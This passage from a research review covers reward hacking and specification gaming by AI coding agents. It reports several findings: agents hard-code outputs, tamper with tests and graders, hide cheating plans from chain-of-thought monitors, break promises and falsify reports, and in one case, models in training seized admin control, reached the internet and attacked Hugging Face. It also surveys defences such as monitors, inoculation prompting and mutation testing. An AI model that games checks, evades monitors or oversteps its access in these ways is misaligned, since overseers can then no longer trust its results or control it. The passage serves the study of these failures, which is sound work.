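They then tested this on a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, which had to replace a series of digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint with those two digits right and the earlier ones wrong. Before GRPO, the model was trained on 30% correct answers, 30% answers copied from the hint and 40% answers that the verifier would reject. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers on test prompts, but only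 2.2% were correct.

A verifier's low error rate before training doesn't guarantee a good result. Egashira and colleagues had one verifier accept answers that were slightly too high or too low, and another accept errors in only one direction. The second verifier made fewer mistakes at the start but led to worse final accuracy, probably because it trained the model to err consistently in that direction.

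False negatives were less harmful, even when the verifier rejected every answer in English. One model learned to answer in Chinese, and the other inserted repetitive English words that confused the language detector. Both still learned the arithmetic, although more slowly.

All these errors were artificial, and the tasks were simple. The wider evidence is also limited, since 44 of the 46 training studies that Gupta and Joshi reviewed use a Qwen model, and most of the tasks are mathematical.

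### Four Goodhart effects in code

Hard-coding is one of several ways that optimizing a proxy can go wrong. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four Goodhart effects, each of which can occur in programming.

| Effect | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing the best score also selects for errors in the score | A developer times 100 versions of a function once each and keeps the fastest, which probably had a lucky run |
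| Extremal | A relationship that holds in ordinary cases breaks down at extreme values | Shorter functions usually have fewer bugs, but the very shortest leave out error handling |
| Causal | Someone raises the proxy in a way that does not affect the goal | Reliable projects often have high test coverage, so a team adds tests that run the code but check no results |
| Adversarial | An agent with other goals takes advantage of the proxy | An agent that gets a reward for each bug it fixes adds bugs in order to fix them |

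Every inexact measure is subject to the regressional effect, but a developer can allow for it. If real speed differences and timing errors are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, a version that appears 2 milliseconds faster than average is probably only about 1 millisecond faster. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the extremal effect as harder to anticipate, because behavior changes sharply once optimization leaves the ordinary range.

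The effects often occur together. Training can have an extremal effect by moving a model toward unusual programs for which passing the tests no longer indicates correctness. If the model also learns to pursue the reward itself, training also has an adversarial effect. Manheim and Garrabrant call one adversarial case the cobra effect, after a story about colonial India in which the authorities paid for dead cobras and people began to breed them.

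### When a proxy is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a formal definition of a proxy that optimization could turn against its purpose. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, which may involve chance. Here it is one version of the generator. A proxy is hackable if there are two policies, A and B, such that

proxy(A) < proxy(B) and goal(A) > goal(B).

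In other words, switching from A to B improves the score and makes the real result worse.

Any test suite that a wrong program can pass is hackable by this definition. Suppose policy A writes a correct program half the time and one that crashes the other half, while policy B always writes the wrong program that passes. B passes 100% of the time and A at most 50%, even though only A ever writes a correct program.

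Skalse and colleagues prove a much more general result. If every policy is possible, including random mixtures, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the goal does, or if the proxy or the goal gives every policy the same score. There are useful exceptions when the set of policies is limited. Suppose a robot can clean any combination of three equally important rooms, and always makes the same choice. Rewarding it for cleaning two of the rooms is unhackable, because a choice that earns more reward never leaves fewer rooms clean. Rewarding it for only one room is hackable, because cleaning that room earns more than cleaning the other two.

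The definition requires only that a harmful change be possible. Training may never find policy B, and Skalse and colleagues call their own definition arguably too strict. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) makes the same criticism and argues that a definition should apply only to reasonable proxies and set a threshold for harm. The resulting definition, as *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates it, requires the proxy to correlate with the real goal under a starting policy. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximizes it achieves less of the real goal than the starting policy.

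In the hard-coding example, if honest attempts cannot improve, always hard-coding gives the highest pass rate but lowers correctness from 30% to zero. If the model could learn to write a correct program every time, it would get the same maximum reward without hard-coding. The strategy it learns would then depend on its initial behavior and on which strategy is easier to learn. False negatives can give gaming the higher reward. If the tests reject 10% of correct programs, a model that is always correct gets an average reward of 0.9, while one that always hard-codes the expected outputs gets 1.

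### Scores that rise and then fall

The best-known measurements of over-optimization come from language models that predate ChatGPT. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied reward models, which learn to predict which of two answers people prefer. Collecting enough human judgments was too expensive, so they used a large reward model as the "gold" standard. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy models on those labels. Then they optimized a language model's answers for the proxy's score and tracked how the gold score changed.

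The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimization by d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which indicates how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original model's. For best-of-n, which keeps the top-scoring of n answers, this divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. The gold score, starting from zero, followed these curves:

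best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d).

The constants α and β depend on the proxy model and its training data, and differ between the two methods. With best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β). If α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, the score peaks at 1 with about 150 answers and falls to about 0.66 with 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data with up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

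Larger proxy models and more training data reduced the problem. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to the extremal effect, since optimization moved the answers away from those the proxy was trained on. A regressional effect with normally distributed errors would leave the gold score lower than the proxy predicts, but would not make it fall. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that noise alone can cause a fall if very large errors are common enough, because the highest scores then come mostly from errors. The experiment had no adversarial effects. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to produce them, and warned that stronger models might break the pattern.

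With pass/fail verdicts, plain resampling levels off instead. All passing programs score the same, so a longer search does not favor unusual ones.

The success rate can fall if the user ranks the passing programs. Suppose 30% of programs pass and 1% of those are lookup tables, which run faster than any correct program. A user who takes the first program that passes gets a lookup table 1% of the time, while a user who draws a fixed number of programs and takes the fastest that passes gets one whenever the sample contains one.

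| Programs drawn, up to | First that passes is correct | Fastest that passes is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 5 | 82% | 82% |
| 14 | 98% | 95% |
| 100 | 99% | 74% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 5% |

The third column rises and then falls, like Gao and colleagues' curves. At first, more draws make it more likely that a correct program passes, but later they mainly make it more likely that a lookup table is drawn and selected.

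Training can lower precision even without any ranking, because it changes which programs the model writes. In the hard-coding example, the verifier only returns pass or fail, but precision drops from 97% to 7% in five rounds.

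## What happened when models were trained on imperfect tests

In an early study of gaming during training, *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a reasoning model on coding tasks. A reasoning model writes out its thinking before it answers. This one learned to make tests pass without solving the tasks, and it often wrote down its plan first. Rogero quotes several of these plans in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. One plan was to "circumvent verify to always return true". In another, the model wrote that the tests only call the main function and check what it returns, so it would report success immediately whenever the input was empty.

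A monitoring model that read the agent's written plans caught far more cheating than one that saw only the agent's actions. But when training penalized the agent for writing plans to cheat, it learned to hide its intent and kept cheating.

### Screening the tasks

*The Verification Horizon* describes how Alibaba's Qwen Team tried to prevent such cheating while training its coding agents. The tasks came from the team's SWE-Universe collection, and an agent earned a reward if its patch passed the task's tests.

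Some tasks were unsuitable because their descriptions were only a few words long or referred to private Slack discussions that the agent could not read. The Qwen Team therefore built a model judge that explores the project, runs commands and reads the tests to check whether the description is clear enough to work from and whether the tests match it. Several copies of the judge vote on each task.

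Measured against human labels, five versions of the judge had F1 scores of 0.91 to 0.95 for clarity but only 0.75 to 0.81 for the match between description and tests. Judging the match is harder because it requires working out what the tests check. The judge did best when it could also see the developers' fix.

The team then trained a model called Qwen-Turbo on tasks the judge had approved. It scored higher on SWE-bench Pro and a multilingual version of SWE-bench than when trained on unscreened tasks, but there was little difference on SWE-bench Verified.

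Tasks that a model never solved were much more likely to be faulty than tasks it usually solved. A developer who collects unsolved tasks as hard training material will therefore collect many faulty ones. Training on faulty tasks also favors gaming, as does training on any task that honest attempts rarely pass.

### Which behaviors went with passing

A good task can still leave shortcuts open. The Qwen Team had already deleted later versions of each project from the project's history and cut off network access for tasks that did not need it. It then used an automated reviewer to check Qwen-Turbo's training runs for suspicious behavior. Overall, 60% of the runs passed the tests, and the last column below is calculated from that rate.

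| Behavior | Share of runs | Pass rate with it | Pass rate without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fits the patch to the visible tests | 30.0% | 52% | 64% |
| Searches the project's history | 21.1% | 57% | 61% |
| Shapes the patch around the grader | 8.8% | 56% | 60% |
| Tampers with the program that runs the tests | 8.3% | 41% | 62% |
| Looks up a fix elsewhere | 7.0% | 62% | 60% |
| Retrieves a copy of the solution | 4.3% | 72% | 59% |
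| Tampers with the tests' expected results | 3.7% | 47% | 60% |

Fitting the visible tests was the most common of these behaviors, and runs that did it passed less often. The few runs that retrieved a solution passed more often. The team concludes that its precautions had reduced the advantage of the shortcuts inside the project, but that actively searching for solutions still helped runs pass.

The table cannot establish this, because agents may take shortcuts mainly when a task is hard. Suppose 1,000 runs are on easy tasks and 1,000 on hard ones, with these results:

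| | Runs that fit the visible tests | Other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks | 90 of 100 pass (90%) | 720 of 900 pass (80%) |
| Hard tasks | 200 of 500 pass (40%) | 150 of 500 pass (30%) |
| All tasks | 290 of 600 pass (48%) | 870 of 1,400 pass (62%) |

In this invented example, fitting the tests raises the pass rate by ten points on both kinds of task, yet the runs that do it pass less often overall. The numbers are close to the real ones, with 30% of runs fitting the tests and a similar difference in pass rates. Methods such as GRPO compare attempts at the same task, so training would reinforce fitting the tests despite its negative overall correlation with passing.

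Even a shortcut that lowers the pass rate can still be rewarded often if it is common. In 10,000 runs at the rates the team measured, about 1,550 would fit the visible tests and pass, compared with about 310 that would retrieve a solution and pass. Roughly a quarter of all rewarded runs would involve fitting the tests.

The correlation for retrieved solutions is easier to believe, since a copy of the developers' fix should pass the developers' tests. But differences between tasks could explain part of it too, for instance if copies are easiest to find for well-known projects that the model already understands. The team would have to run the same tasks with retrieval blocked to measure its effect.

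### A monitor that lowers the reward

The Qwen Team then added a monitor to training. It checks each run's commands, network requests, file edits and final patch against a list of patterns, such as opening the original change on GitHub or searching for its identifier. A match lowers the reward. After each stretch of training, a reviewing model examines recent runs, mainly ones that passed or triggered the monitor, and the team adds recurring new tricks to the list.

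The list needs updating because agents look for ways around a fixed block. Rogero says that when the Qwen Team blocked certain GitHub actions in an earlier project, agents tried to perform them with other commands.

The team tested Qwen-Turbo after training with and without the monitor. A clean solution passes the tests without triggering the monitor, and a hacked solution passes but triggers it. The last column shows the ordinary pass rate, which is the sum of the clean and hacked rates.

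| Benchmark | Clean solutions | Hacked solutions | All passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 36.49% → 64.98% | 41.35% → 0.70% | 77.8% → 65.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 50.73% → 66.33% | 23.76% → 0.84% | 74.5% → 67.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 33.43% → 50.27% | 20.61% → 0.13% | 54.0% → 50.4% |
| Average | 40.22% → 60.53% | 28.57% → 0.56% | 68.8% → 61.1% |

Training with the monitor lowered the ordinary pass rate on all three benchmarks. Someone comparing only pass rates would have preferred the model trained without it, although over 40% of that model's passes were hacked. During the unmonitored training, the pass rate stayed high while clean solutions declined sharply toward the end, much as in the earlier hard-coding calculation.

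The main weakness of this comparison is that the same monitor was used to penalize cheating in training and to determine what counted as cheating in the evaluation. The 0.56% covers only cheating that the monitor detects, and training still rewards any cheating that the monitor misses. The clean solutions also only had to pass the benchmarks' own tests, which accept some wrong patches.

The monitor could also have counted some of the unmonitored model's legitimate solutions as hacks, because an agent may look at a forbidden page and still solve the problem itself. But clean solutions rose by 20.3 points, so the monitored model would have fewer legitimate solutions only if more than about 70% of the other model's supposed hacks were legitimate.

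### Attempts that earned nothing

Some shortcuts need no penalty because the grader can undo them. *FrogNano* (Kim, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a small coding agent of the same name, which Microsoft Research trained from a model with 4 billion parameters. Another model wrote the roughly 1,500 training tasks, each with hidden tests that supplied the reward. Over five rounds of training, the agent's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 39.4% to 61.5%.

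Kim and colleagues then audited runs from successive versions of the agent. A search for suspicious patterns, such as inspecting the project's history or editing test files, flagged 21.3% of runs. Three model judges voted on the flagged runs and confirmed that 2.5% of all runs contained an attempt to hack, most often by weakening a test. The confirmed rate stayed at or below 3% in every round. None of the attempts worked. For example, if the agent edited a test, the grader restored the original.

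A blocked attempt to weaken a test earns no reward itself, so training should not make such attempts more common. They may have persisted because an agent can fail to weaken a test and then pass by solving the task. Gaming also spreads more slowly when honest attempts often pass, so the choice of tasks may have helped limit it. In most rounds, Kim and colleagues aimed for tasks that the current agent solved about half the time.

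The 2.5% is not directly comparable with the Qwen Team's much higher rates. The monitor flagged 37.8% of the unmonitored Qwen model's runs on the three benchmarks, whether or not they passed. The closest equivalent for FrogNano is the 21.3% that the pattern search flagged, and the judges confirmed fewer than one in eight of those flags when they read the runs. If many of the Qwen monitor's flags were also false, its figures overstate the hacking.

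Although no hacks succeeded, the rewarded programs could still be wrong. Even in the last round, only 37.6% of the requirements in the task descriptions matched at least one hidden test, so an agent could ignore much of a description and still get the full reward.

### When a model gives the reward

The Qwen Team also trained models to write web pages, which ordinary tests cannot judge well because a page can run without errors and still look broken. The team's first judges scored pages from screenshots, and one version also used the source code. Models trained on these static judges learned to write longer and longer code, which raised their scores.

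The team then built a judge that tries out the page. One model plans a series of clicks, scrolls and form entries, a browser carries them out, and another model scores the recording. When the judge's scores were used as the reward, the code's length stayed stable and test scores were higher. In a separate experiment, the team had a model write four versions of each page and fine-tuned it on the versions the judge preferred. The model's score on a benchmark graded by people rose from 78 to 84.

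OpenAI accidentally trained a model to mention goblins and similar creatures more often. According to Rogero, the reward model OpenAI had built to encourage a "nerdy" personality gave higher scores to answers that mentioned them. OpenAI then used the trained model's answers to train later models, which mentioned the creatures too. Unlike the artificial experiment with the word "python", this happened in a commercial product.

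### Does training make models follow the grader?

Besides reinforcing particular tricks, training might teach a model the general strategy of working out what the grader rewards and doing that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model behaves the same as one that follows its developers' wishes as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

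The study, by Apollo Research and OpenAI, separates the two by changing what a model believes:

1. A language model writes thousands of documents, such as news articles and company memos, that describe a preference of the grader and an opposite preference of the user or developer. For example, the grader might prefer single quotation marks in code and the user double ones.
2. The researchers fine-tune one copy of the model on these documents, and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped.
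3. Both copies do the same coding tasks, and the researchers compare how often each follows the grader.

Changing only what a model believed about the grader did not work. In a preliminary experiment, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain coding style. It concluded that the leadership must support European law, and adopted the style. The researchers could not state the preferences in the prompt either, because a capable model may recognize the test and choose what it thinks the evaluators want to see.

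They applied the method to four versions of o3, saved at different points of a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader when it conflicted with another authority. Their behavior changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader, such as user against leadership. This makes it less likely that later versions were just better at absorbing whatever the documents stated.

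Another experiment was about honesty instead of coding style. The agent had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish the task only by breaking the promise.

| | Documents state that the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents state that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early version breaks its promise | 40% | 24% |
| Late version breaks its promise | 87% | 9% |

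The late version's 87% was close to its rate before it had seen any documents. The pattern was similar in a second test, in which the agent could falsify a report.

These experiments measure behavior, and a model can do what the grader rewards without mentioning the grader. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that o3 and newer models also increasingly reasoned about how a task was graded or supervised during parts of their capabilities training, even in games.

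Learning to hack tests also seems to increase reward-seeking. Redwood Research, a nonprofit, had trained two open models on coding tasks where they learned to edit the test files. Højmark and colleagues measured how far the models' choice between two coding styles shifted toward the one the grader preferred. For gpt-oss-120b, the average shift was 33 percentage points before the hacking training and 86 after it. For Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the models had apparently learned more than how to edit tests.

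The evidence on o3 comes from a single training run and mostly from short tasks. It also depends on fine-tuning, which could change a model in ways the researchers did not intend. They had to adjust the documents many times before the method worked reliably.

In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) tested four pairs of open models. Each pair had one model from before and one from after training that used reinforcement learning to improve reasoning. They used eight situations in which a model could score well by doing something unintended, such as inventing a summary of a missing article. The trained model did this more often in all four pairs, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. The average increase was 301% in coding situations and 43% in the others. Part of the increase may reflect greater ability, because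 the earlier models sometimes made too little progress on a task to reach the shortcut.

### Does gaming spread to other behavior?

In November 2025, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* that models that learned to cheat on tests also developed more seriously harmful behavior. They gave models information about possible hacks, either in prompts or in training documents, and then trained them in coding environments that Anthropic used for its real models. According to Rogero's summary, models that learned to hack became much more likely to deceive, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Further training with human feedback removed this behavior from casual chats but not from more complex tasks. Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" for broadly harmful behavior that results from narrow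 training.

Outsiders could not repeat the experiment exactly because Anthropic's models and environments are private. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) built an open version at the UK AI Security Institute, described in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They used CodeContests problems with three deliberate weaknesses. For instance, a program could pass by exiting with the code that signals success, or by returning an object that compares as equal to any expected answer.

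In one setup, the prompt described the hacks and asked the model not to use them. All four models, from the Olmo and gpt-oss families, learned to hack under most training settings. Their rate of misaligned behavior, averaged over several tests, was at most 6.4%. In another setup, the models had learned about the hacks from 70,000 documents, and the prompt did not mention them. Both Olmo models learned to hack and had average misalignment rates between 5.7% and 12.8%, while the gpt-oss models did not learn to hack.

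Most of the increase came from a few tests. In the run with the 12.8% average, the model framed a colleague in 65% of cases but misbehaved in only 2.5% to 5.5% of cases on three other tests. Golechha and colleagues also ran the same training with the weaknesses removed, and one model still drifted slightly toward misalignment. They conclude that hacking appeared consistently in their experiments but misalignment did not.

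Khursheed, Morris and Roger (November 2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, tested whether teaching a model good principles first would prevent the damage. They gave gpt-oss-20b a "constitution", a set of rules that included being honest and never gaming an evaluation. They trained it on documents about the rules, then on example answers, and finally with rewards from a model that judged whether gpt-oss-20b followed the rules. They then trained it in coding environments where hacking earned a reward.

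Coding training raised the original model's hacking rate from 3% to 38% on LiveCodeBench tasks with contradictory tests. Models with a constitution also learned to hack after the same training. Devoting roughly a quarter of the training to questions about the constitution made no difference, even though some of those questions were about gaming a measure.

The principles still had some effect outside coding. On short writing tasks, such as a thank-you note graded by how often it uses words like "grateful", the models with a constitution hacked about half as often as the original model. But when they hacked in large software projects, monitoring models detected it less often, apparently because they hacked on tasks where hacking is harder to notice.

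Khursheed and colleagues found that the coding training had little effect on the models' other behavior. The models took harmful actions slightly more often in simulated workplaces, but severe emergent misalignment stayed near zero. One model with a constitution lied more often on an honesty test, though ordinary training on bug fixes had a similar effect.

The same study also rewarded models for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems. The models with a constitution were slower to learn this but ended up giving harmful answers at about the same rate as the original model. In 92% of those answers, they first argued that their rules did not apply, for example because a homemade blade was "just a small weapon". The original model did so in 34% of its harmful answers. This suggests that a model can keep its rules while learning to argue that they don't apply.

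In most of these experiments, the researchers made hacking far easier than normal. *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*, a 2026 study by Qi, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic, also used deliberately hackable environments. Documents with information about hacks may themselves have an effect, since they alone increased misalignment in two of the four models that Golechha and colleagues tested, before any reinforcement learning. Khursheed and colleagues did not use such documents, but every coding environment in their training was hackable, and they tested only one fairly small model.

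According to Rogero, models in training at OpenAI in 2026 exploited weaknesses that nobody had deliberately planted in an internal software system. They did so for over two months, first to pass messages to each other and later to gain administrator control. OpenAI noticed only when the system crashed in early July. It removed their access, fixed the flaws and continued training. Days later, the models found another way to communicate, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on their assigned tests. This behavior was far more serious than editing a test file, but without a comparison model, nobody can tell how much of it came from rewarding earlier exploits.

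### Permission to hack

When a prompt forbids hacking but the reward favors it, training teaches the model to disobey as well as to hack. Developers can avoid teaching disobedience by telling the model during training that hacking is acceptable, then leaving out that permission when people use the model. This method is called inoculation prompting. In the postage example, an agent that lists the prices for 1, 3 and 5 kg breaks an instruction to write a general function, but follows an instruction to make the tests pass by any means. The program is equally bad either way, but the model is rewarded for disobedience only in the first case.

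In its production study, Anthropic found that inoculation prompting reduced the spread to other behavior, and recommended it as one protection among several. Rogero notes that researchers do not fully understand why it works and have found gaps. For example, *Conditional Misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the bad behavior may stay hidden until something in the context triggers it.

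The open replication did not reproduce the benefit. Golechha and colleagues trained a small Olmo model six times, each with a different instruction, ranging from a request to hack to a warning that hacking is misaligned. The model learned to hack every time, and did so soonest when the prompt asked it to. On the tests for disrupting a monitor and framing a colleague, the runs with instructions that permitted or requested hacking had the highest rates of bad behavior, the opposite of what Anthropic found. Each instruction was tested in only one run and the differences were not clear-cut, so this is weak evidence against the method.

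Permission also does not improve the code. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* compares it with two methods that act on the reward, in a coding environment where Qwen3-4B, another small model, could overwrite the tests. One method penalized runs with detected hacking, and the other gave them a negative reward. The best interventions performed about as well as training in an environment that could not be hacked.

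## Making the check harder to satisfy wrongly

Besides changing the prompt or the reward, developers can make the tests harder to pass with wrong code. They first need to know what their current tests miss.

### Planting bugs to test the tests

In mutation testing, a tool makes many copies of a correct program, plants one small bug in each, and runs the test suite on every copy. *Test vs Mutant* (2026) defines the mutation score as the share of these copies, called mutants, that fail at least one test. The deliberately failing tests in SWE-Bench++ check a parser in a similar way.

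Here is a correct version of the duration function:

```python
def minutes(text):
    hours, mins = text.split(":")
    return int(hours) * 60 + int(mins)
```

A mutant that subtracts the minutes instead of adding them returns 30 for "1:30", so the original three tests catch it. They also catch a mutant that multiplies by 61 and one that ignores the minutes, but they miss one that uses `hours[0]`, the first digit of the hours. The mutation score is three out of four, and the surviving mutant shows that the tests need a time with two-digit hours, such as "10:15". Test coverage doesn't reveal this gap, because the three tests already run every line.

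Some mutants, such as one that adds the two terms in the opposite order, behave exactly like the original, so no test can catch them. *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026) points out that no algorithm can always recognize these mutants, though they are usually few. The main drawbacks are the computing time, since the suite runs again for each mutant, and the time someone spends on the survivors. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) describes tools that reduce the time spent on survivors by passing them to a language model, which writes tests to catch them.

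Models can also plant subtler bugs than those produced by a fixed rule such as "swap plus and minus". *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026) gives a model a task, a correct solution and a weak set of tests, and asks it to write a wrong program that passes those tests. It then uses the larger hidden test suites of HumanEval+ and MBPP+ to confirm that the program is wrong. Each success is a false positive that the developer can study before a generator produces it by accident.

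A high mutation score means that f, the false-positive rate, is low for planted bugs, but f may still be high for the generator's own mistakes. A planted bug is one small change to a correct program, which doesn't reproduce larger mistakes such as basing the program on the wrong rules for how a company counts days of leave.

Mutation testing also needs a correct program to start from, which is a problem for newly generated code. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?*, studied about 100,000 tests that 11 language models wrote for 318 pieces of Java code with known bugs. When the models saw the corrected code, test coverage and mutation scores gave some indication of which model's tests would catch the real bugs, but were far less useful for comparing suites by the same model. When the models saw the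 buggy code, coverage became unreliable and mutation testing did not apply, because it requires every test to pass on the original program and so discards the tests that reveal the bug.

When a model writes tests from faulty code, the tests may require the faulty behavior. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) describes a planted bug that made a function in SciPy, a library for scientific computing, raise an error when called with its default settings. A model wrote a test that requires this error, so the test passes on the faulty code and fails once someone fixes it. The study found many such tests in three large projects. The generated suites caught 58.6% of the mutants in the changed code of SciPy, 54.0% in Qiskit and only 16.0% in pandas.

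### Sixty accepted programs

A more direct measurement is to have someone who understands the task examine a random sample of accepted programs. Suppose this person checks 60 and finds nothing wrong. If a share w of all accepted programs were wrong, the chance of such a clean sample would be

(1 − w)⁶⁰,

which is 4.6% for w = 5%. A wrong share of 5% or more would therefore produce this result less than one time in 20. In statistical terms, the wrong share is below about 5% with 95% confidence (the exact limit is 4.9%).

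The upper limit on the error rate falls slowly as the sample grows. It takes a sample of about 300 programs with none wrong to show that fewer than 1% are wrong, as with the rows of the payments file. If three of the 60 programs are wrong, the best estimate is 5%, but the upper limit rises to about 12%.

Luo, Luu and colleagues used a slightly more cautious formula in their audit of benchmark passes. They found no gaming in 68 tasks that GPT-6 Astra had passed on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, and put the upper limit on the gaming rate at 5.35%. Their interval is two-sided, with 2.5% in each tail, and would give an upper limit of 6.0% for a sample of 60 with no gaming found.

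This method measures precision directly and covers the mistakes the generator actually makes, but the result depends on the reviewer. Luo and colleagues had two team members independently examine 39 passing runs, and the two agreed on whether the pass was legitimate in 34. If a reviewer misses half of the wrong programs, finding none in a sample of 60 shows only that fewer than about 10% of passing programs are wrong.

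A team needs a new sample whenever the generator, the tests or the tasks change, or when it allows more attempts per task. It also needs one after improving the tests in response to errors, because the new tests will catch the errors that prompted them.

### Properties, second implementations and round trips

If the tests miss too much, a team can add checks that don't require anyone to work out each expected output by hand. Three common kinds take one line of code each:

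| Check | Code | A wrong program that survives |
|---|---|---|
| Property | `assert is_ordered(sort(xs))` | A sort that drops some elements |
| Second implementation | `assert leave_days(a, b) == old_leave_days(a, b)` | One that subtracts the dates, if the old program does too |
| Round trip | `assert unpack(pack(data)) == data` | A compressor whose two functions both return their input unchanged |

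A property-based test checks a rule on many generated inputs instead of a few chosen examples. In *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026) use the example of sorting, where the test must check that the output is in order and that it contains the same elements as the input. These two rules define sorting completely, so a wrong program can pass only if the test generates none of the inputs on which it fails. Hypothesis, the Python library in their study, tries 100 inputs by default. A fault that affects 1% of generated inputs would therefore go undetected in about 37% of runs.

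Most programs have no such short and complete definition. For these, differential testing, which compares a program with a second implementation, can check the whole output. The second implementation might be an old version, a standard library, or a slow program that is easy to verify. This method misses errors that both programs share and flags intended differences as errors. A round-trip test needs only the inverse function, but the two functions' errors can cancel out, as they did with the payments file.

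Naziri and colleagues tested how well language models write such checks. In the more successful of two systems, a coding agent reads a program's code and documentation, proposes properties, and writes and runs tests for them. When a test fails, the agent decides whether it has found a bug or the test is wrong, and it revises any test it judges wrong. The targets were ten widely used programs, including the PostgreSQL database and the GCC and Clang compilers.

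The agent, which used Claude Opus 5, took most of its properties from the documentation. About 54% of its tests checked a condition on a single result, 21% compared related runs of the same program, 19% compared the program with another implementation, and 3.5% were round trips. One test compared the ArangoDB database's text-replacement function with Python's. Given an empty string, Python returned an empty string, but ArangoDB returned `null` with a warning. The developers confirmed the bug and merged a fix the next day.

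The researchers reported 180 bugs found this way. Other people had independently reported 44 of them. Of the remaining 136, maintainers had confirmed 65 and rejected 3, and the rest were awaiting a decision. Most of the 180 bugs (156) were wrong results, and the other 24 were crashes, hangs or uncaught errors.

People had tested these mature programs for years, so the method should find more faults in newly generated code. But many of the agent's failing tests were false alarms. Two of the researchers examined 30 distinct failures from one part of the study and judged only nine to be real faults. A team that automatically rejects every program that fails a generated property will therefore reject some correct programs. Writing the tests cost about $2.20 per documented feature, not counting the time people spent judging the failures.

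The agent's revisions can also remove a useful test. In one PyTorch session, the agent found and reported a failure, but its final test no longer generated the input that caused the failure. Some generated tests skip awkward cases from the start. A PostgreSQL test discards every query the database rejects, so it cannot detect when the database rejects a valid one.

Suppose a property check rejects four-fifths of the wrong programs that the existing tests accept, and no correct ones. On the earlier hard task, where 1% of programs are correct and f is 10%, the check lowers f to 2% and raises the precision ceiling from 9% to 34%. A second check helps only to the extent that it catches errors the first one misses, as with the verifiers that Weaver combines.

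### Tests the agent has not seen

Held-out tests catch stored outputs and many cases of unintentional overfitting, as SpecBench showed, but they give the agent less feedback while it works. They also become less reliable with repeated use. If a team tries 100 versions of a program and keeps the one with the best held-out score, it has selected for the errors those tests miss, even though the agent never saw the tests.

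Public test suites have a related problem, because a model may have memorized them in training. A developer can alter the tests so that the memorized outputs are wrong. In the postage example, a test for 3 kg could become one for 2.3 kg. The developer then needs the new expected output, which is easiest to get from a trusted reference program.

*Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) uses both methods. Its benchmark has 69 tasks of 5 to 15 steps each, and every step starts from the code the agent wrote earlier. An agent might build an interpreter for version 5.1 of the programming language Lua and then upgrade it release by release to 5.5. The agent often gets some public tests to run while it works, but in most tasks the grader uses hidden ones. Where the official test suites are public, the grader adds altered versions. In the tasks on the Ethereum blockchain, for example, the altered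 tests have different account balances and computation limits, which change the expected results.

The tasks in which agents speed up existing code need a similar precaution. During development, the team tested a program that cached its outputs and reused them when inputs repeated. It seemed to run 194 times as fast as the original, while the reference solution was 38 times as fast. The grader now changes the inputs each time it measures speed.

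Other tests in the benchmark are meant to catch generated programs that do nothing useful. Lua's `assert` function stops a program when a condition is false. An interpreter that ignored `assert` would still run every valid test program to the end, so the suite also includes programs that must stop with an error. Similar tests would have revealed that the C compiler built by parallel agents accepted invalid programs.

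The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, passed 56.8% of individual steps but completed every step in only 18.5% of its attempts at whole tasks. The agents' own tests were often too weak to reveal their mistakes. In 52% of failed steps, the agent reported that the work was complete and mentioned no problem. In a task on web page layout, Claude Fable 5.1 passed all the public tests but miscalculated the size of one kind of element. The public suite had two tests for this feature, and the hidden suite had 22.

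According to Zeng, Liu and Lin, successful attempts at the same steps differed from failed ones mainly in what the agents compared their work with. In one task, two agents made the same unrequested library upgrade, which changed how an application handled two web requests. One agent compared the new version with the original application, noticed the difference and undid the upgrade, while the other failed the task.

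### Gaming or a gap in the tests?

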